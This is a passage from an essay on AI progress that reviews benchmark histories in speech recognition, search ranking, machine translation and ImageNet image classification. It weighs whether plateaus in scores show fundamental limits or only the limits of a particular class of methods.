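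Pierce's claim was about what general speech recognition requires, so it bears on the second premise, not the first. He didn't predict that scores would stop rising. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, quotes him as granting that systems could get 95% of words right under some conditions, while performance fell drastically under others. Pierce even thought pattern matching was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science".

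### Telephone calls from 1995 to 2010

The best-known test of conversational speech recognition comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* describes it as 2,438 calls of five to ten minutes among 520 speakers of American English. The callers were strangers talking about an assigned topic. Their spontaneous speech turned out to be much harder to recognize than speech read aloud, and results on read speech alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. According to *Learning string edit distance*, in the summer of 1996 the same technology got under 5% of words wrong on read speech and more than 45% wrong on Switchboard.

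The university speech laboratory ISIP records that the best system in the first full evaluation, in April 1995, had an error rate of 43%, or 50% if it didn't adapt to each speaker. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that a Cambridge University system reached 19.3% in 2000 and IBM's reached 15.2% in 2004. The error rate therefore fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004.

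Two papers at a 1995 meeting put machines within a factor of ten of human error rates in speech recognition and expected incremental improvements to close the gap. Levinson (1995), who introduced the papers in *Speech recognition technology*, thought machines were much further behind and that catching up would take a revolution in thinking.

By 2010 some observers had decided that progress in speech recognition was over. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes the writer Robert Fortner's claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", with about 20% of words still wrong. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats the claim and adds that more data or computing power "made no difference". If that were true, it would be the pattern we would expect from a fundamental limit.

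Error rates kept falling for the first few years after they supposedly levelled off, with IBM reaching 15.2% three years later, down from 19.3%. That drop probably understates the improvement, since the two figures come from different recordings and the 2004 set seems to have been harder. An IBM network from 2017 had an error rate of 7.2% on calls from the 2000 test and 10.1% on those from the 2004 test.

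After 2004 the evidence is thin. *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a page by the US standards institute NIST about its test series, lists telephone speech in the rounds of 2002, 2003 and 2004, but only recorded meetings in those from 2005 to 2009. Fortner himself wrote that funders had withdrawn their support. Much of the official testing had stopped, and it would be wrong to call these years a plateau without knowing how much work continued. Progress was slow, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that was due to the methods and how much to the loss of interest.

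### Deep networks and the comparison with people

Researchers first applied deep networks to Switchboard in 2011. Karnofsky reports that the word error rate fell from about 24% to about 16% that year, but the 24% must come from a simpler system than the best of the older kind, because IBM's had already reached 15.2% in 2004. Deep networks made good results easier to achieve. Saon and colleagues remark that by 2015 several groups could reach 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM's old one.

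Then the error rate dropped quickly. IBM reported 8.0% in 2015 after combining several kinds of network and training them on almost 2,000 hours of calls. Microsoft reported 5.8% in 2016 and IBM 5.5% in 2017, so the rate fell by about 17% a year from 2015 to 2017. In 2015, Saon and colleagues had extrapolated from the historical trend and forecast human accuracy "within the next decade", probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Microsoft claimed human accuracy the following year, with a system also trained on about 2,000 hours of speech.

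Much of the gain came from better guesses about which words were likely. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a test at Microsoft in which researchers kept the part of a system that analyses sound and changed only the part that predicts words. The error rate fell from 8.6% with a table of four-word sequences to 6.6% with networks that could draw on all the preceding words and others that read the sentence backwards. This fits Pierce's observation that listeners guess much of what they hear. It also shows that a machine can guess better if it is trained on more than a few neighbouring words.

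Whether speech recognition systems had matched human accuracy depended on which people they were compared with and how hard those people tried. To measure human accuracy, Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to a commercial vendor's weekly workload without telling the transcribers that it was a test. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors than the transcribers on that test.

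IBM's researchers thought that Microsoft's figures for human error were too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they had three transcribers each listen to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague checked the transcripts. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system did worse on both, at 5.5% and 10.3%, which meant about 50% more errors than the transcriber on CallHome. Both studies' results can be valid, because Microsoft's system matched professionals working under ordinary conditions, while IBM's was less accurate than a transcriber taking extra care.

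CallHome is the more informative of the two tests. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight other conversations, and Saon and colleagues say that their models are very good at memorising the speech patterns of their training speakers. A low error rate on Switchboard therefore partly reflects familiarity with the speakers rather than the ability under test. CallHome has different speakers and a more casual style, and the gap between machine and human performance was much wider on it. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) puts the best published Switchboard error rate at 4.3%, which is lower than that of IBM's best transcriber, but the familiar speakers make it hard to conclude that machines recognise speech better than people do.

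### Speech outside the benchmark

The published tests leave out many of the conditions in which people use speech recognition. Switchboard's callers were native speakers of American English, and the recordings keep the two telephones on separate channels, so systems rarely have to separate overlapping voices. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems*, a group from Johns Hopkins University, two Polish universities and the company Avaya tested commercial systems on its own recordings and found error rates well above the best published ones. Accent also affects accuracy. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies and found an average error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones.

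The number of languages that speech recognisers cover has grown quickly. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of models for more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that its largest model had a character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but with characters instead of words, below 10% in 78% of them. The error rate was 10% or higher in the other 350 or so, although hundreds of the 1,600 had no speech recogniser before.

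The same general methods now work for hundreds of languages, which is what one would expect if there were no fundamental limit. But error rates depend heavily on how closely the speech resembles the training data, and a single curve for Switchboard doesn't show this. Pierce was writing about speech in general, where progress came later and has been smaller than on familiar speech.

### Church's warning about easy gains

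Church helped bring statistical methods back into language research around 1990. He recalls that the field was stuck on hard problems and short of money, so he and his colleagues set a modest aim and chose tasks that a program could do by looking at a few neighbouring words. They called this picking low-hanging fruit. By 2011 he thought the approach had worked too well, because students were learning the methods without learning their limits. He expected the next generation to find most of the easy tasks done and to have to deal with the facts of language that short word chains cannot capture.

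Church, who had helped to choose the tasks, made the same complaint about that choice as Winston. He added that the problems left for later would be harder. There was some evidence for this at the time, as Church notes that attempts to handle long-distance dependencies had mostly fixed a few unusual cases and broken more common ones.

Church was right that word chains were nearing their limits. Five years later, Microsoft's networks with unlimited word history beat the four-word table by a wide margin. These gains came from larger learned models that found their own features, which he didn't foresee. He had suggested that the field might swing back towards linguistic theory in the 2010s, as it had in the 1970s, and that speech recognisers would soon need to use stress. A new model class thus made further progress after the easy gains from the old one had been made. This is some evidence against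 using Church's warning as a forecast for statistical learning as a whole, though it doesn't rebut his point that the order in which people choose problems makes progress look smoother than it is.

### How to score a ranked list

A search system returns a ranked list of documents, so a useful score has to reflect both whether it finds the relevant ones and how high it ranks them. Human judges first mark which documents are relevant to each query. For example, a system might place a query's three relevant documents first, fourth and ninth.

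One common measure is average precision. At each relevant document, the scorer calculates the share of the list so far that is relevant, then averages these shares. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/9, so the average precision is 0.61.

Recent papers more often use nDCG@10, which covers only the first ten places and gives less weight to relevant documents further down. A relevant document at rank *r* is given a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1).

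1. The three documents earn 1, 0.43 and 0.30, which add up to 1.73.
2. A perfect list would have them in the first three places, where they would earn 1, 0.63 and 0.50, or 2.13 in total.
3. The score is 1.73 / 2.13 = 0.81, which papers usually write as 81.

Two simpler measures are also used below. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant document. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results, or another cutoff the tester chooses.

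### Gains that didn't add up

For many years retrieval researchers tested their ideas on collections from TREC, an annual evaluation that NIST runs. Typically, they added an idea to a baseline system and reported a higher score. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) checked whether these improvements had accumulated. It compiled, in date order, the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on four groups of TREC collections, going back to 1998 for one conference and to 2004 for the other.

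Dozens of the papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was no upward trend over the whole period. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reported "no overall gain in absolute retrieval effectiveness".

Weak baselines explain how papers can keep reporting gains while the best score stays the same. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30. One team adds its idea to a baseline of 0.22 and gets 0.24. Another starts from 0.23 and gets 0.25. Each has a real gain of about 9% over its own baseline, but neither has beaten the best system or tested whether its idea would improve that system. If gains of 10% accumulated, seven of them would nearly double the score. Armstrong and colleagues found that many baselines were below the median of the systems originally entered at TREC, and that only a handful of experiments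 beat the best original entry.

Nine years later, Lin (2018) complained that little had changed. In language processing, he wrote, researchers tend to copy the previous paper's table of results and add a row, so readers can see at once whether the newest system is the best. Retrieval researchers, by contrast, compared their results with "cherry-picked" points.

This result counts against inferring progress from published gains. Scores had plateaued by 2008, although a reader who counted successful papers would have thought the field was healthy. The plateau was clearer than the one in speech recognition because work and testing both continued in information retrieval.

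But the plateau was on a particular kind of task. In TREC's ad hoc tests, systems rank documents mostly by their text, with fairly few human judgements to learn from. Web search companies could also learn from which results people clicked on. Church points out that click logs tend to be more informative than the documents, since the web has more readers than writers. Google's search business was thriving in the same decade that the academic scores did not improve.

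### Neural ranking and the BRIGHT benchmark

The flat scores had two plausible explanations. The collections might have had little room for improvement, because judges disagree about relevance and no ranking can satisfy all of them. Or the methods might have reached their limits. Most of them scored a document by the words it shared with the query, with extra weight for rare words. Such a system ranks a page about "motor cover" low for the query "car insurance", even if the page is highly relevant.

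The methods turned out to be the larger part of the problem. In January 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho took BERT, a network that Google had trained on a lot of ordinary text, and trained it further to judge whether a passage answered a query. A fast word-matching system first picked out candidates, and BERT then processed the query together with each candidate and reordered the list. On MS MARCO, a benchmark of real questions from web users, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.28 for the previous best system to 0.36. Similar gains followed on one of the older TREC collections. Lin, who had been a prominent doubter of neural ranking, withdrew his objections in print later that year.

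Information retrieval improved suddenly after ten flat years, and the improvement came from outside the field. BERT had already learned that "car" and "motor" are related from text that had nothing to do with search, so it didn't need many queries with relevance judgments to learn it. The earlier lack of progress came from a limit of word matching with small training sets, and it would have been right to call that a roadblock for those methods.

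For most queries of this type, the right passage is still one on the same subject as the query. *BRIGHT* (2024) introduced a harder benchmark, in which finding the right document takes some reasoning. For example, a programmer might describe a fault, and the relevant page might explain a function that the programmer didn't mention. *QReason* (2026) counts 1,384 queries in BRIGHT, in fields including economics, psychology, mathematics and coding.

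The benchmark is designed to make matching by topic fail. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how this was done for questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Annotators treated the pages linked in good answers as relevant, then searched Google for decoys, which were pages on the same topic that did not meet the asker's need. In other parts of the benchmark, the retrieval system must find a solved problem that uses the same theorem, or documentation that would help with a programming task.

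The best system in the original tests scored 24.3 on nDCG@10. With three relevant documents per query, a system would get about that score by finding one of them and placing it third. The best score was still below 30 when the search also used a language model's written reasoning about the query.

Scores rose quickly once people trained systems for such queries. ReasonIR, a retriever from researchers at Meta and several universities, reached 36.9 in April 2025 with a second system reordering its results. ReasonRank, which reasons in writing before it orders the candidates, reached 40.6 that August. Both scores are much better than the original ones but far from saturation, and *QReason* still described the benchmark as challenging in September 2026. Part of the gain comes from language models reasoning around the search, so that part isn't evidence that the retrieval step alone has learned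 to reason.

### A limit on single vectors

Reading the query together with every document is slow, so many systems that search millions of documents turn each one into a single list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and store it in advance. They turn the query into a vector too, then score each document by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al., 2025) shows that vectors of a given length cannot produce every possible set of top results.

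Vectors with two numbers show why. Each document is a point on a plane, each query gives a direction, and a document scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

1. Among any five points, with no three in a line, four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Call its corners *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, in order.
2. Imagine a query to which only *A* and *C* are relevant. Both must score higher than *B* and *D*.
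3. The diagonals cross at a point between *A* and *C*, so the score at that point lies between theirs and is higher than the scores of *B* and *D*.
4. The same point also lies between *B* and *D*, so its score cannot be higher than both of theirs. No query vector can therefore put *A* and *C* on top.

Training doesn't help, since the argument holds wherever the points are. The general version uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The *sign rank* of the table is the smallest rank (number of independent rows) of any matrix of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. Vectors of length *d* produce a matrix of scores with rank at most *d*. Subtracting a cut-off from each row, so that relevant documents come out positive and the others negative, raises the rank by at most one. It follows that

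*d* ≥ sign rank − 1.

To test real systems, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. Its documents state what various people like, and its queries ask who likes a particular thing. Each of the 1,000 queries has two relevant documents from a set of 46, and together the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. In the full version, which places these 46 among about 50,000 documents, the first hundred results from leading embedding models included fewer than a fifth of the relevant documents, even though the questions are simple. Models with longer vectors did better. Training on similar examples barely helped, which suggests that the poor results weren't due to unfamiliar material.

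The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't prove which pattern of relevance is hardest, and chose a densely connected one by intuition. When each query has two relevant documents, vectors of four numbers are enough in principle. If document number *t* has the vector (*t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴), then a query whose relevant documents are *a* and *b* can have a vector that gives each document a score of −(*t* − *a*)²(*t* − *b*)², apart from a constant. This is zero for *a* and *b* and negative for every other document, so the right pair always comes first, however many documents there are.

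No practical system could use that solution. With 50,000 documents, the largest number in a vector has 19 digits, while the usual number formats keep about seven, and the vectors are unrelated to what the documents mean. Vectors of 4,096 numbers are long enough for LIMIT, but the models still fail because training doesn't produce usable vectors at ordinary precision. In the previous section's terms, most of the failure on LIMIT probably comes from the limits of training rather than from limits on what the model class can express, which are the subject of the theorem.

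Other kinds of search system avoid the bottleneck. Word matching in effect uses one number for every word in the vocabulary, and it found most of LIMIT's relevant documents, as expected when query and document share the key word. Systems that store a separate vector for each word of a document did better than single vectors but were still far from perfect. A language model that reads the query and documents together has no such limit, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents. Doing this for a whole library would take far too much computation. Search engines therefore often select documents with vectors and then rank them with a slower model, which cannot recover a document that the first step missed.

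### Scores in both fields

The record supports a weaker version of the first premise. The best scores improved a great deal over 25 years or more, but the improvement depended on changes of method, and gains slowed or stopped between those changes. So far, a plateau in these fields has meant that a class of models had little room left to improve, and it has been a poor predictor of what the next class could do. The table lists the main results. Only figures from the same test are directly comparable, and even the early Switchboard figures come from several sets of calls.

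| Test | Date | Measure | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1995 | Word error rate | 43% | |
| Switchboard | 2000 | Word error rate | 19.3% | |
| NIST telephone calls | 2004 | Word error rate | 15.2% | |
| Switchboard | 2015 | Word error rate | 8.0% | |
| Switchboard | 2016 | Word error rate | 5.8% | 5.9% (Xiong and colleagues) |
| Switchboard | 2017 | Word error rate | 5.5% | 5.1% (Saon and colleagues) |
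| Switchboard | 2022 | Word error rate | 4.3% | |
| CallHome | 2015 | Word error rate | 14.1% | |
| CallHome | 2016 | Word error rate | 11.0% | 11.3% (Xiong and colleagues) |
| CallHome | 2017 | Word error rate | 10.3% | 6.8% (Saon and colleagues) |
| TREC collections | 1998–2008 | Mostly average precision | No overall gain | |
| MS MARCO | January 2019 | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.36, up from 0.28 | |
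| BRIGHT | 2024 | nDCG@10 | 24.3 | |
| BRIGHT | August 2025 | nDCG@10 | 40.6 | |
| LIMIT, single vectors | 2025 | Recall in the first 100 | Below 20% | |

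## Progress in translation and image understanding

Translation and image recognition improved even less evenly than speech recognition. Machine translation nearly died out in the United States in the late 1960s and took decades to become useful. In image recognition, one entry to a 2012 contest cut the error rate by more than a third in a single year. In both fields, later tests qualified claims of human-level performance.

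### Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) contains the best-known argument that machines would not translate well without human help. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy.

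"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, so a translator into French has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. When English readers see that a toy box is in the pen, they pick the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel explained that they know a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. No dictionary or translation program contained this fact, and he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly.

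Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that a long context is enough only for an intelligent reader, who already knows a lot about the world. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences use the same words, but "pen" means something different in each. A program that only checks which words are nearby will treat both sentences alike and get one of them wrong.

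Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this idea "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He added that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

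The argument holds even if such sentences are rare. If one sentence in a hundred depends on knowledge that the machine lacks, an editor must check all hundred, because nothing marks the bad one. Bar-Hillel therefore recommended machines that help human translators. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that a system which has done most of the work needs only a little more effort to do the rest. He expected the last fifth to take many times the effort of the first four, and a few percent to stay out of reach however much effort was made.

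Bar-Hillel's claim about a missing ingredient is unusually specific, because he identifies the ingredient, explains why translation needs it and gives a sentence to test. Bar-Hillel (1962) later strengthened the forecast, writing that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of translation by qualified people, even for scientific texts. But in the same passage he described the field as stuck without "a radical change in the whole approach".

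### The ALPAC report

The US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reached a similar view. Its chairman, John Pierce, wrote his sceptical letter on speech recognition in 1969, three years after the committee's report. *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no one had produced machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed editors to make its output useful, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

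The committee cited a test in which people read English translations of Russian scientific documents. With raw machine translations, readers were 21% slower than with human translations in both physics and earth sciences. Their comprehension was 29% lower in physics and 25% lower in earth sciences. The machine translations conveyed most of the meaning, but they were unpleasant to read and sometimes misleading.

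The report prints the output of four systems on one article about space biology, and it contains several real cases of Bar-Hillel's problem. In a list of crops that includes wheat, peas and carrots, two systems gave "onion/bow" and left the reader to choose, because Russian uses one word for both. In another passage, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". The samples were also harder to read than sentences from a public demonstration by Georgetown and IBM ten years earlier, because the demonstration had used simple, selected sentences such as "They prepare ammonite" and the later systems were translating ordinary text. The difference in readability therefore did not mean that the field had gone backwards.

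The committee thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but didn't rule one out, and it wanted basic research on language and computers to continue. It saw no practical need for machine translation. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Because so few were working on the problem, the slow progress that followed is weak evidence of a limit, as it was for speech recognition after 2004.

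### Translation by counting

Around 1990 a group at IBM began to translate by statistics instead of hand-written rules. It trained its models on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. To translate an English sentence *e*, such a system looks for the French sentence *f* with the highest value of

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*).

P(*f*) is the probability of the French sentence on its own, which early systems estimated with the kind of word chain described earlier. P(*e* | *f*) measures how well the English matches the French, and the system estimates it from how often words occur in paired sentences. Later systems translated short phrases instead of single words. By Norvig's count, statistical systems led in nearly every language pair by 2011.

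Some invented numbers show how such a system might handle Bar-Hillel's sentence.

1. *Stylo* corresponds to "pen" in 80% of its uses. *Parc* does so in only 2%, because it usually means a park.
2. French texts contain "dans le parc" fifty times as often as "dans le stylo", since people spend a lot of time in parks.
3. On a common scale, *stylo* scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and *parc* scores 0.02 × 50 = 1. The system chooses *parc*, which is correct.
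4. Now the sentence is "The ink was in the pen". If the word chain looks back only two words, it still sees just "dans le", so the scores are the same and the system puts the ink in the playpen.

The system translates Bar-Hillel's famous sentence correctly without any information about sizes. Only the matching sentence about ink shows that it lacks this information, and Bar-Hillel meant his pair of sentences about the inkstand to serve the same purpose. One correct translation is therefore poor evidence that a system has the knowledge he described.

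### Neural translation

Neural systems replaced those based on phrase counts within a few years, and Google began moving its public translation service to them in 2016. One network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Each vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "pen" can have a different vector in a sentence with "ink" than in one with "box". A second network, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. Before producing each word, it computes a weight for every source vector and takes the weighted average, a step called attention.

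Researchers often score translations with BLEU, a 100-point measure based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English–German test from 2014, the best phrase-based system scored 20.7. Google's network scored 24.6 in 2016, and the first transformer scored 28.4 in 2017. These are large gains for three years, though BLEU becomes less informative as systems improve, because two good translations of a sentence may share few phrases.

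### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system had equalled human translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested the system on news articles from the 2017 round of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine and human translations. This definition is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. Theirs was fairly large, with at least 1,827 assessments of each system.

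Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system, which combined nine networks, averaged 69.0, and human translations that Microsoft had bought for the study averaged 68.5. Microsoft's and Google's public services scored 56.0 and 54.1. WMT's own human translation, which was known to contain errors, scored 62.1, so using it as the human baseline would have led to a claim of superhuman translation. Hassan and colleagues didn't claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

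Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging isolated sentences had hidden the difference between human and machine translation. They hired professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years of experience, to judge the same human and machine translations. Four compared the translations with the Chinese original and chose the one that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the English and chose the better text. Each rater judged both whole articles and single sentences, from a sample of 55 articles and two sets of 120 sentences. Läubli and colleagues left out articles originally written in English, because their "human translation" would have been the original text.

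| Question | Unit | Chose human | Chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 |
| English style | Sentence | 106 | 66 |
| English style | Article | 99 | 44 |

The table leaves out ties. The translators had no significant preference on the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human version in the other three conditions. The study is small and the raters often disagreed, but the shift towards the human version is large.

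One of the articles shows where the difference comes from. It was about a new app, which the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. Each name might be acceptable on its own, but Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. This was a limit of the design, much like a word chain's fixed memory, and engineers could remove it by giving the network more text at once.

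### Results from WMT

WMT's general translation task now covers much more than news, and large language models have overtaken purpose-built translation systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that even these models had not solved translation.

A year later the organisers made the test harder (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They used a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate to select the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. Systems received whole documents. For 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, annotators marked each error in a paragraph and then scored the paragraph from 0 to 100. For the other two, they classified the errors under a stricter scheme.

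The organisers ranked a human translation alongside the systems for 15 of these pairs. In nine of them, annotators rated at least one system significantly higher than the human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was the best system overall. But the human translations in such tests are not always good. Microsoft's researchers had noticed that crowd workers often start from a machine translation, and that some barely know one of the languages. The systems often beat the translations WMT commissioned, but those translations may be well below the best that people can do.

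The best system's average score was above 90 for eight of the 14 pairs scored this way. It was 82.0 for Egyptian Arabic and 82.1 for Italian, but only 11.5 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Different people scored different languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but harsher scoring could not plausibly explain a gap of 70 points. Bhojpuri, which also has little training text, scored 94.5. It is closely related to Hindi, so a model can probably reuse much of what it learned from Hindi, while Maasai has no close relative that is as well documented.

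Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because systems worked from automatic transcripts with errors in them. Surprisingly, fiction scored highest. Kocmi and colleagues point out that they hadn't selected the stories for difficulty, and that scoring translations by counting errors may reward one that is correct but loses the author's voice. In special test suites, systems still had trouble with unusual spelling, complicated sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender. The 2026 results are due at WMT (2026) in Budapest on 28 and 29 October.

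### What became of the pen

Large language models now usually choose the playpen when they get the whole story. This proves little, because researchers have quoted the sentence for more than sixty years, and a model trained on web text has probably seen it together with the explanation. Tests on other ambiguous words are better evidence. In 2023 Vivek Iyer, Pinzhen Chen and Alexandra Birch tested translations of sentences with rare or numerous word meanings, on which ordinary neural systems often failed. With suitable examples or extra training, language models matched or beat leading translation systems in four of five language directions. (The Winograd Schema Challenge tests a similar ability with pronouns.)

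Bar-Hillel held that good translation needs knowledge of the world, and nothing in the record refutes this. Translation improved most when systems started to learn from huge amounts of text unrelated to translation, as one would expect if he was right. He also held that no machine could have such knowledge, because someone would have to supply a universal encyclopedia. This was wrong, since models learn from ordinary text which things fit inside which, and nobody has to list the facts. So it's fairer to say that later systems met his requirement than that they refuted it, at least for everyday facts.

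A defender could answer that the models have a statistical substitute for this knowledge, as Kay thought, and that it will fail in cases the text doesn't cover. The score for Maasai doesn't settle this, since those systems mostly lacked knowledge of the language rather than of the world. New sentence pairs like those about the inkstand would be a fairer test.

His forecast held for about half a century, and the systems that did better came from the kind of radical change he had allowed for in 1962. His warning about the last few percent has also held up. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best system for a language often scores below 90 on a paragraph. People would still want a translator to check all of a machine-translated contract or drug label.

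### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

Progress is easier to track in image recognition, because the ImageNet challenge set the same task every year. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the systems then had to name the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error that Karnofsky cited, which allows five guesses per photograph.

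| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

The early winners used features that people had designed. A typical system measured the directions of edges around many points in the picture, summarised the measurements in a long vector, and trained only the last step, which turned the vector into a label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network that learned its features from the pixels. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each corner. The runner-up, which used designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous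 year's winner, so the older approach seems to have stopped improving around the time the new one arrived.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989, but it was trained on a much larger scale. ImageNet supplied far more labelled pictures than earlier collections, and two graphics cards made for computer games could train the network's 60 million parameters in under a week. A simpler rule for switching units on also made training faster, and randomly disabling units reduced memorisation. More data, more computing power and ordinary refinements removed the earlier weakness of these networks, so that weakness was not a fundamental limit.

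The later winners used deeper networks, but beyond a few dozen layers, adding more made plain networks worse even on their training data. The 2015 winner avoided this by adding each block's input to its output, so that the block only had to learn a correction to that input. It had 152 layers, compared with eight in the 2012 winner.

From 2015 the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was below the human figure of 5.1%. That figure comes from one person who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images. A second person, who had practised less, got 12.0% of a smaller set wrong. People had particular trouble with fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 breeds of dog, so the comparison mostly shows that networks are better at memorising a long list of categories. By 2017 the contest was close to saturation, and the organisers ended it.

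### New photographs for old labels

Researchers had tuned their networks on the same ImageNet images for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with the test. To check this, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a new test set of 10,000 photographs in 2019. They followed the original method as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same source and having crowd workers label them in the same way. The networks' accuracy, this time measured on a single guess, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which equalled about five years of progress on ImageNet.

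The ranking of the networks hardly changed, however. A network that scored one point higher on the old images scored, on average, slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their designs to the old test, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they didn't. The gains were real, although the old scores overstated how well the networks would do on even slightly different pictures.

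Part of the fall came from the way the new pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues matched old and new images by the share of crowd workers who accepted the label. With only a few workers per image, some unclear pictures pass by luck, and more do so when the pool contains many unclear ones. This made the new test harder than the matching suggested. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

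ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues also published in 2019, was designed to be harder. Photographs on the web usually show a chair upright and in a room. Barbu's team paid people to photograph household objects at home in assigned positions, such as a chair on its side or a hammer on a bed. The collection has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories. Leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on those 113 than on ImageNet. Ali Borji later recovered about 10 to 15 points by cropping the images to the object, but a large drop remained.

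A person would recognise the chair, so the networks had learned something narrower than what a chair looks like. More varied training removed most of this weakness, which could have been the sort of limit that critics expect. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network scored 32.6%. A year later Google's CoCa reached 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet without training on either set.

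### Counting, spatial relations and diagrams

Naming an object is a small part of understanding a picture, and vision-language models are built to do more than that. An encoder turns the image into vectors, and a language model processes them together with the words of a question. This lets the model answer questions about how many objects there are, where they are or what a diagram means.

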